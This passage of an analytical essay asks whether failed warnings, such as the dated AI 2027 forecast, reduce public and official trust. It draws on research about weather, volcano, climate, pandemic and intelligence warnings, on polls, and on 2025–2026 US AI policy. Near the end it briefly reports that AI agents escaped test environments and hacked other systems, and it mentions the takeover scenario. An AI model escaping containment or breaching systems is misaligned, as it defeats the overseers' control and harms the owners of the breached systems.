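Residents and forecasters also disagree about what a false alarm is. Officially, a tornado warning is a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the stated area and period. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, and some of them spoke of being lied to. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm. People may therefore judge a careful but unlucky forecaster very differently from one who seems careless, even if their records are the same. The survey only weakly supports this, since people's definitions did not predict whether they took shelter.

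Hurricanes are a better comparison for warnings that require people to do a lot, because leaving home for several days is far more disruptive than spending ten minutes in a basement. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who had faced evacuation orders for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran within two months in 1996. They found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation made people ignore the next order. Residents relied more on their own view of the danger, and many felt that official orders didn't account for their circumstances. LeClerc cites an older analysis in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again, but also later research in which people gave false alarms as one of their reasons for staying.

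People may tolerate false alarms about hurricanes because they can follow the storm on television for days, see it turn away, and understand why the warning failed. In research on warning systems for drivers, people also tolerated more false alarms when they could recognize the cause. A tornado warning usually ends without public explanation, and the National Weather Service has no routine way of telling residents that it was a false alarm.

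### Events that nobody warned about

Forecasters could avoid false alarms by warning less often, but more harmful events would then arrive without a warning. The 40% threshold in the road-salting game had this effect.

American tornado forecasters have made a similar trade. *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2017) reported that they had raised their threshold for issuing a warning, although their skill had not changed. False alarms became less common, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change because of his finding about casualties.

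There is only limited evidence that an unwarned disaster damages trust more than a false alarm does, though people often assume so. The assumption is plausible, since a family that loses its house has more to be angry about than one that spent ten minutes in the basement. Ripberger and colleagues linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the National Weather Service. In the Indian phone service, farmers' answer rate was 3.4 percentage points lower after unforecast rain and 4.5 points lower after a false alarm, and the two figures are too close to rank. The estimate for unforecast rain is also less certain, because most of the calls came during the monsoon and unforecast rain was much rarer than false alarms.

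Unwarned events may also make people more cautious while reducing their trust in the forecaster. In the British experiment, a third group had a 47% chance each season of an extreme season that nobody had warned them about. They later paid more for protection, both with and without a warning. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected the increase without a warning, but not the one after a warning. These people may have learned that the world was more dangerous than the forecasts suggested. After a warning, they also gave less attention to the exact probability, so they risked overspending on minor dangers.

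The practical case for accepting many false alarms is strongest when an unwarned event can kill. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) compared the costs of false alarms and unwarned eruptions at five volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. In one calculation for Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they set the cost of a false alarm at $0.5 million and assumed that a fifth of unwarned eruptions would each cause a catastrophic loss of $20 million. An unwarned eruption therefore cost $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, they estimated that acting on their forecasts would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms.

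Ardid and colleagues did not measure trust. The savings they report depend on people still obeying an alert after 40 earlier ones, and they recommend warning more readily only if the public complies. If hikers began to ignore trail closures after 20 alerts, the benefit could disappear.

### Dated predictions of climate catastrophe

Weather warnings usually concern the next few hours or days, so predictions of climate catastrophe are a closer parallel to *AI 2027*. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 such predictions, starting with the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates had passed without the predicted catastrophe, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a press release from the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon.

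About 43% of the predictions left out any uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their predictions, and non-scientists in fewer than half. Predictions that did not mention uncertainty also had more results in online searches. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's preference for non-scientists may be a preference for certainty. Fame could also explain some of the pattern. One of the repeat forecasters was the then Prince Charles, who would probably attract more attention than a climatologist even if he mentioned uncertainty.

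David Rode and Paul Fischbeck also compared how far ahead people had placed the catastrophe. The average was 22 years for the 11 predictions made before 2000 and 21 years for the 68 later ones. According to the press release, the apocalypse is always about 20 years away. Charles did give new deadlines after old ones had passed, but the averages alone don't show that forecasters generally did this. If one person in 1980 predicts disaster for 2000 and a different person in 2005 predicts it for 2025, both look 20 years ahead, but neither has postponed a deadline.

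These are counts of predictions, so the conclusion about trust is an inference. Rode said that repeated failures can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science. Fischbeck compared the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf and said he might stop taking such forecasts seriously. Neither the abstract nor the press release mentions measuring trust. To test the claim, researchers could show some people a list of failed predictions and compare their trust in climate science with that of people who had not seen it. They would also have to check whether any effect lasted and whether it changed behaviour.

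The collection shows one way trust could suffer unfairly. Scientists can be right about a rise in sea level and wrong about the disaster that follows, because people build defences or move. Fischbeck considered many results of climate science solid and thought the trouble lay in inferring consequences from physical events. The temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were mostly accurate over the same decades. Someone who hears only about the predicted catastrophes that didn't happen could wrongly conclude that the temperature projections had failed too.

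Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so, as Rode and Fischbeck point out, people can observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. A perfect record of failure is therefore weaker evidence against the next such forecast than it appears. If each generation faced a real 10% risk of extinction, the survivors would still have seen only false alarms. This argument doesn't apply to most of the 48 predictions, however, because the collapse of an ecosystem or the flooding of a city would leave witnesses. So would most of the steps that lead to extinction in *AI 2027*.

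Some of the predictions, such as Charles's warning of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse", applied only if people failed to act. The public may forget that condition, and trust depends more on what people remember than on how a grader would score the prediction.

### How far this applies to AI scenarios

The experiments give good reason to think that false alarms can reduce action, at least slightly, when people receive many similar warnings from one source. Dated AI scenarios differ in most of these respects. The students faced 60 nights and the farmers got a forecast every five days, so both groups could learn from repetition. The main year of *AI 2027* ended more than two and a half years after the scenario was published, and few readers will follow enough scenarios to work out how often they fail.

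It isn't obvious whether this makes the effect larger or smaller. In the farmers' trust model, the first few results count most, and *AI 2027* is the first AI forecast many people have ever checked, which suggests a miss could do a lot of damage to trust. But its readers get much more evidence in the meantime because they use AI at work and read about what it can do, while a farmer who hears that rain is coming on Thursday learns little more before then.

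Residents in the tornado studies had no clear idea of the official false-alarm ratio, partly because nobody had told them which warnings had been false. Many people won't remember in 2028 what a website predicted in 2025, but journalists may remind them. If so, the damage to trust would depend on both how wrong the forecast was and how the press reports the miss.

The National Weather Service also has no real equivalent in AI. Its mistakes are clearly its own, whereas forecasts about AI's future come from rivals who disagree about dates. If *AI 2027* proves wrong, the public might lose trust only in its authors, or in everyone who warns about AI. In the survey of Indian farmers, under the broader definition of a false alarm, stated trust fell by 16 points for weather forecasts in general and by 12 points for the service that had made the mistake. This is slight evidence that the damage spread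 to other forecasters, but other services may have been wrong about the same rain, and under the stricter definition neither drop was statistically significant.

Tornado and AI warnings also call for different actions. A person can shelter from a tornado alone, immediately and at almost no cost. Slowing down AI would cost companies a great deal of money and require governments to cooperate, and an ordinary reader can do little beyond voting or supporting a campaign. The hurricane research is more relevant than the tornado research because evacuation is expensive, but families still decide for themselves whether to leave.

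Weather forecasters can regain trust after a mistake by being right next time. Residents of Oklahoma have seen real tornadoes, and the farmers who began with five good forecasts forgave more of the later errors. Nobody has seen an AI take over the world, so people who warn about it can't point to a time they were right. They can build a record only on smaller forecasts, which most of the public will never hear about.

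## What is known about AI forecasts and public opinion

Only one published experiment seems to have varied the date in an AI forecast to see how the public reacts. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran it in March 2024, a year before *AI 2027* came out, and reported the results in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). A nearer date made almost no difference to what people thought.

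### Jobs lost in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each of these groups read a different arrival date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as limiting automation, retraining workers and paying a universal basic income.

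People who read a nearer date were generally no more worried about losing jobs than people who read a distant one, and no more supportive of any of the policies. Together, the three groups that saw a date were somewhat more worried than the control group, but their policy views were the same. The 2060 forecast alone raised worry about job loss significantly. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from Menon's university, suggests that people may have found 2060 more believable.

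The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a gap of up to about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could be due to chance.

If reading "2026" instead of "2060" barely changes people's opinions, seeing 2026 end without transformative AI might barely change them either. The public also expects slower progress than specialists do. In LEAP's survey from April and May 2026, the public's median year for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. People who never expected AI to transform the world in 2027 would not have to change their minds if it didn't.

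But this inference is weak, because people can learn something from a missed date that they can't learn from its announcement. Someone might ignore a neighbour who predicts a house price crash by March, then decide in April that the neighbour isn't worth listening to about money. Menon and Zhang measured views on jobs and policy, and they acknowledged that they had not tested how credible people found expert forecasts. Their experts were also anonymous, so participants would have nobody to blame for a miss, while *AI 2027* has five named authors. The study also dealt with job loss, which is a much more familiar danger than an AI takeover.

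One of the three dates, 2026, has almost passed. If Menon and Zhang can still reach their participants, they could ask the 2026 and 2060 groups in January 2027 how much they trust a new warning about AI. Many participants will have forgotten a short text they read almost three years earlier, but that would also be worth knowing.

### No direct test of a failed AI prediction

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown people a failed AI prediction and then measured their trust in a new warning. People who argue about whether failed predictions reduce trust in later AI warnings therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as research on weather warnings.

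The closest study from 2026 is about a warning that had not yet been proved right or wrong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimated probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

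The event took place two months after newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had "delayed" the end of humanity, so at least some people were still receptive after those reports. But people who choose to attend such a talk are unusually interested in the danger, and the study had no control group. Because it surveyed attendees only just before and after the event, it can't show whether their new estimates lasted, or how they would react if a predicted date passed.

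A direct test would not be difficult, as with failed climate predictions. Researchers could compare people who had read about a failed AI prediction with people who had not. They could also test whether distrust spreads to other forecasters by telling some participants that a new warning came from the same forecaster and others that it came from a different one.

### When people see an expert make a mistake

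Two recent experiments measured how a visible error affects trust in an expert, though neither expert was a forecaster. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with a simulated human adviser. In three of the six versions, the adviser missed an invalid course choice. The adviser or an AI assistant then corrected the mistake, so everyone ended up with a valid timetable. People who had seen the error still trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again.

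In a medical follow-up by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), 166 people imagined being patients and watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for blood clots. Some of the technicians made an error and had to repeat part of the scan. In the combined data from the two experiments, errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert that both had collected, including those for integrity and benevolence as well as expertise. By analogy, people may see a forecaster who misses a date as less honest and less well-meaning, even though an honest forecaster can easily be wrong.

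The error had no clear effect on trust in the AI assistant or in the expert and AI as a team. This is slight evidence that the public would blame a failed forecast on its authors and not on everyone who warns about AI. However, the assistant had given correct help, whereas other AI forecasters may have praised *AI 2027* or made the same mistake.

Someone who gives an event a 40% chance by 2027 has not necessarily made an error if it doesn't happen, whereas an adviser who overlooks a rule clearly has. The participants judged an expert after a single simulated encounter, had nothing of their own at stake, and were not tested on whether they would listen to a later warning. Each version of the timetable experiment had only about 26 people, too few to rule out that some ways of correcting an error do less damage than others.

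*No harm in being self-corrective* reports that the public found scientists more trustworthy when they criticized their own work and intended to reform it. These scientists had volunteered the criticism, whereas the adviser's and technician's mistakes came out in front of the client. The same article describes an earlier study in which people trusted psychology less after learning about proposed reforms, so admitting a problem doesn't reliably increase trust.

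### What the polls recorded

If disappointing AI news or reports of a postponed catastrophe made the public less worried, repeated polls might show it. The main events to check are the poor reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the January 2026 coverage of Kokotajlo's revised forecast. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. But several American pollsters asked the same questions before and after both events. The table draws on two Pew Research Center publications, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*, as well as Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026).

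| Source | Answer | Earlier reading | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February) |
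| Gallup | Some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University | The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% (April 2025) | 47% (March) |

None of the three measures of concern fell. Pew's rose by two points, which could be chance, since the June 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The big change in Pew's series came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, when concern rose from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, also found that worry had risen since 2023 and then barely moved between the summer of 2024 and early 2025.

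Polls taken closer to the two events also show no obvious shift in opinion. At the end of June 2025, 47% of Americans expected AI to affect society negatively (YouGov, 2025). The figure was 45% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted on 8–11 August, just after GPT-5 came out. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points. In mid-February, after the January coverage, YouGov (2026) reported that opinions about AI's effect on jobs and the economy had not changed significantly since September.

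Those questions don't closely match the subject of *AI 2027*, but YouGov has also asked whether people are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. It therefore fell nine points and then rose six before any main date in *AI 2027* had passed. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but that wording covers more than AI, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

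The polls on trust are harder to interpret. The share of respondents with low confidence in AI companies was 59% in both of Pew's surveys, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The share with low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI shifted even more, falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the two surveys explains these opposite shifts much better than a revised forecast does.

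Other developments in the same period could also have affected public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that Americans and others had hardly ever searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI chatbots. GPT-5 had been released only a few weeks earlier, so researchers could not use a poll from that autumn to separate the effects of the two events. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and the under-30s, whose concern about AI rose most in the past year, also became much more pessimistic about jobs. Chatbot use grew too, from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations describes further possible causes of a backlash, including AI surveillance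 and the American military's use of AI in Iran.

So many things affect public concern that a small cry-wolf effect could easily go unnoticed. If reports of a delayed catastrophe lowered concern by two points while news about jobs raised it by four, a poll would show only a two-point rise. The effect might also be too small for a national poll to detect. If 5% of adults saw the January coverage and a fifth of them stopped being concerned as a result, national concern would fall by one point, less than Pew's margin of error.

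Concern about AI is also different from trust in the people who warn about it. Someone could dismiss *AI 2027* as a false alarm and still become more worried about AI because a friend lost a job. The nearest measure of trust in AI experts comes from *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, by Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues, which used a national panel from 2023 to 2025. Americans rated AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Since "AI scientists" covers both people who build AI and people who warn about it, the lower ratings may reflect distrust of the builders and some agreement with those who warn. The study came out in June 2025 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2025), so it can't measure reactions to GPT-5 or the January coverage.

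If people stopped believing in the danger, politics might not change much, because few of those who believe in it treat it as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of the whole sample put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme, and jobs and children were the most effective.

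About 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top issues, according to Jain's figures. These voters are probably more likely than most people to follow forecasts, join campaigns and notice when a predicted date passes. But they make up only about 60 of the 3,008 people surveyed, so even a large loss of trust among them would hardly show up in a national poll.

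## What policymakers do after a warning seems to fail

A national poll can't show much about the few people who decide whether to act on a warning. Unlike a newspaper reader, a minister who hears that an AI forecast has failed will probably deal with the same forecasters again next year, and may lose money, allies or a job by acting on a false alarm. A minister who dislikes a warning can also usually find a qualified expert who disagrees with it.

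### How officials decide whom to believe

Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011), in *Worse, Not Better?*, examined how the European Union handles warnings of war. Officials judge a warning partly by the reputation its source has built up in past dealings with them. Qualifications and a good track record help, but close political advisers tend to have more influence than neutral intelligence analysts. Officials may believe such an adviser about a humanitarian disaster after ignoring the same message from a charity.

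Analysts lose credibility if they warn too often, but they can't build a track record if they rarely warn. Officials also want to know what will happen and when, while good political forecasting is usually vague. As Brante and colleagues point out, a planner can do little with a forecast that a country "may become unstable". A forecast that names a month is more useful but much easier to prove wrong.

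In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto study warnings before the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine (2014). They dispute the common claim after disasters that leaders had clear warnings and ignored them, arguing that a warning's success also depends on the type of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the person warning and the person listening. Their chapter on Darfur, *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019), follows Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency, and Mukesh Kapila, the senior United Nations official in Sudan. Both were credible, but they persuaded some organizations and not others, and their influence changed over time. Success could require repeated attempts, new channels and some risk to their careers.

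An official can also believe a warning but do nothing because action looks too expensive or unlikely to work. So if governments don't act on AI warnings in 2028, that alone won't show they have stopped trusting the forecasters.

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, described two further obstacles in a talk covered by MIT News. Decision makers ask which other experts agree, and they discount disasters that have never happened. Warnings about an AI takeover have faced both obstacles, because experts disagree about the risk and no such takeover has happened.

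### How officials respond to new evidence

Officials learn from research. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors and other officials would pay to see study results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. But they may not give all results the right weight.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Before seeing any results, the officials were more optimistic than the researchers about how well development programmes would work. They were also more certain, although they knew less about the programmes.

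In the main test, people estimated how far a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment from 90%. They then saw results that included one figure two percentage points above or below their estimate. Vivalt and Coville calculated the weight each person gave the new results, from 0 for ignoring them to 1 for adopting them fully. Good news raised the weight by about 0.17 in an analysis that allowed for some imprecise answers. Among people whose weight was between 0 and 1, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. People also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a result was, though the evidence for this was weaker.

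Vivalt and Coville simulated how these habits would affect someone who read six studies. That person would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs. They would also be 95% sure that the truth lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should be 3.2 points wide. The officials did not appear more biased than the researchers, though the sample was small.

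For someone who fears a disaster, a year without one is good news. If officials respond to it as they did to good news about schools, they will lower their fears quickly after a predicted date passes and raise them slowly after the next incident. This is a guess, because an official who has staked a career on the warning may find a quiet year embarrassing, and nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to keep trusting a source that had been wrong.

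### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In January 1976 a new swine flu virus infected an estimated 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of 1918, when flu caused about 546,000 extra deaths in the United States. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), sent his superiors a memo warning of a "strong possibility" of a pandemic and urging them to vaccinate the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March.

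The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013), about 45.65 million people were vaccinated between October and December, when officials stopped the programme because early reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Later research confirmed the link. The vaccine's side effects killed roughly one in every two million people vaccinated.

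Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, soon removed Sencer from his post. He also asked two Harvard professors, a political scientist and a physician, what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), describes how the health authorities gradually lost credibility.

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the damage from the 1976 vaccination campaign was foreseeable. Almost everyone had told CDC director David Sencer that a pandemic was less likely than not. The most likely outcome was therefore a huge vaccination campaign, some side effects and no disease, which would hurt the CDC's reputation. Sencer concentrated on the worst case, and Neustadt and Fineberg could find nobody at his level or above who had considered the harm to the agency. President Ford was fighting a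 primary election and had little credibility of his own, so he relied on that of scientists and the CDC.

The officials had also made it hard to change course. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. Several of the scientists involved did estimate it, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper. Ford had heard that a pandemic was possible and its probability "unknown". This was still true in July, so he had no reason to reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it.

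They predicted that when the CDC next proposed something new in preventive medicine, it would "almost surely" be "tagged as crying 'wolf'". Later events only partly support this. The CDC planned to buy 8–9 million doses for a new seasonal flu programme, but it bought 3.4 million for the first winter and 2.4 million for the second, and the programme ended after 1980. Iskander and colleagues attribute this to tight budgets. An agency with more political influence might have got the money, but nobody can tell from the number of doses alone. The programme had lasting effects on whether the public sought vaccines, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a modelling study.

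Yet the failure also helped prompt the government to plan properly, as did the return of another flu strain in late 1977. The government formed a flu working group across several agencies in 1977 and published its first pandemic plan in 1978. Progress was slow at first. In 1995 fewer than 60% of state health departments saw a need for their own plan.

After the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the return of a deadly bird flu in 2003, states eventually received $550 million to prepare for a flu pandemic, and the federal government began to buy enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, offered the planners lessons from the programme they had helped to run. Bird flu had not caused a pandemic by 2009, when a different virus did, and the planning proved useful anyway. Officials in 2005 had acted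 on a warning very like Sencer's, even though his had failed. But by then bird flu had killed people in several countries, and nearly 30 years had passed since the swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix.

### From Iraq to Ukraine

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made the case to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. Inspectors sent by the American government found no stockpiles, and in 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

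The clearest effect of the Iraq failure on a later decision came in August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus. British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle, but admitted in the debate that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. He lost by 285 votes to 272. Members also had other reasons to vote against him, including doubts about what the bombing would achieve. UN inspectors confirmed the next month that sarin had been used.

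The mistaken American warning about Iraqi weapons in 2003 raised the standard of proof for American warnings 19 years later. When the United States began warning its allies in late 2021 that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine, many of them doubted it. In early February 2022, the State Department said that Russia planned to fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext. Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked for the evidence and said, "I remember WMDs in Iraq." Two weeks later Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, raised the subject himself at the UN Security Council. He acknowledged that earlier intelligence had proved wrong and said he had come to prevent a war, not start one.

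It is much less clear that the intelligence failure over Iraq explains why particular governments were unconvinced. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* soon after the invasion that French intelligence had expected Russia's losses in conquering Ukraine to be far too heavy, and thought Moscow had other options. The French might have made that judgment about Vladimir Putin's intentions even without the earlier claims about Iraqi weapons. British agencies had been as wrong about Iraq as the American ones, yet they agreed with Washington in 2022. France and Germany had opposed the Iraq war from the start. Political closeness may have mattered more than the track record, as Brante and colleagues would expect.

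The warning also came with a possible date that passed without an attack. On 11 February news outlets reported that American officials had told allies to expect an attack as early as the 16th. On the 15th the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman mocked the West, saying its war propaganda had failed. On the 16th Germany's foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack at any time but that nobody had yet given the order. Russia invaded on the 24th.

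Anyone who dismissed the warning on the 17th seemed right for only a week. If an AI forecast misses its date by the same proportion of its lead time, the predicted event could come many months late, and officials could cut budgets or drop a bill before it happens.

### Central banks and repeated errors

Central banks publish inflation forecasts several times a year, so governments and investors can check them often. In an experiment reported in *Building Central Bank Credibility* (2023), Michael McMahon and Ryan Rholes found that people relied less on a bank's new forecast when its earlier ones had been less accurate. Unlike the Iraq case, such an experiment can isolate the effect of a bank's record, because the researchers control what participants know about it. But the participants were not finance ministers, who can't switch to another central bank, so the result may not apply to them.

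The Bank of England underestimated the inflation of 2021–2022. In May 2021 it expected inflation of about 2.5% at the end of the year, but the rate was 5.4% in December and reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In 2024 he reported that other forecasters had made similar errors, and recommended that the Bank publish more alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast.

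The European Central Bank had also badly underestimated inflation. From March 2023 it kept using forecasts but gave them less weight in its interest rate decisions. It based those decisions on the inflation outlook, how fast underlying prices were already rising, and how strongly earlier rate increases were affecting the economy.

That is a sensible response to a forecaster who has been wrong but is still useful. It was possible because the banks had decades of results to learn from and fresh data every month. They also set interest rates, so people had to pay attention to their forecasts even after the errors. *AI 2027* has neither a long public record behind it nor any power over policy.

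### How Washington used the AI forecasts

American officials were using *AI 2027* before anyone could think it had failed. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government might have to slow AI down, Vance took the danger seriously enough to discuss it, but he worried that China would keep going if the United States paused, and he saw that as a reason not to stop. In the story, fear of China leads the committee to keep using a dangerous AI.

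OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, to widespread disappointment. Two days later David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." He argued that they had depended on a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

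Sacks had a point about competition, since the leading companies were closer together than in *AI 2027*, as the AI Futures Project later conceded in its own grading. He also acknowledged that things might change. But the takeoff in *AI 2027* happens in 2027, so one disappointing product in August 2025 could not show that the forecast had failed. Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Others in the same set of interviews feared that Washington was overreacting to short-term disappointments.

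The order of events suggests that the apparent miss did not cause the policy. Before *AI 2027* came out, President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025, and Vance had told a summit in Paris the next month that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Sacks and Krishnan were using GPT-5 to defend a position the administration already held. An official who had supported regulation and dropped it because of GPT-5 would be better evidence of a cry-wolf effect, but it is hard to name one. California's governor still signed SB 53, the first major American law on the safety of frontier AI, less than two months after Sacks's post.

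The posts could still do harm. A legislator who was undecided in 2025 could hear from the White House that the main warning had been disproved, and few legislators would have checked the dates in the story. Officials who feel poorly informed depend heavily on other people's summaries, and Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* that 52% of local elected officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

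### The return of attention in 2026

Within a year, the argument had moved to how governments might slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Elon Musk.

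In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none has become law.

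| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some unintended harm, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

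These proposals rule out the most pessimistic prediction, that one apparent miss would make every official stop listening for good. They don't show that the 2025 episode did no damage, because much else had changed. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, and METR had reported that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in a December report on European plans to investigate them.

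Suppose a senator will support a law if she thinks the chance of a serious AI disaster is at least 10%, and she gets her own estimate by multiplying the forecasters' estimate by her trust in them. In early 2025 they say 20% and her trust is 0.6, which gives 12%, so she supports the law. After GPT-5 her trust falls to 0.4, her estimate drops to 8%, and she withdraws her support. Then new incidents lead the forecasters to say 40%. Her estimate rises to 16% and she supports the law again. Her trust is still 0.4, but someone who looked only at her votes would think it had recovered.

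New capabilities can change officials' minds. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and a similar number in 2023, after it. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Other events that year may have contributed, but it is hard to think of a forecast that has moved officials as much.

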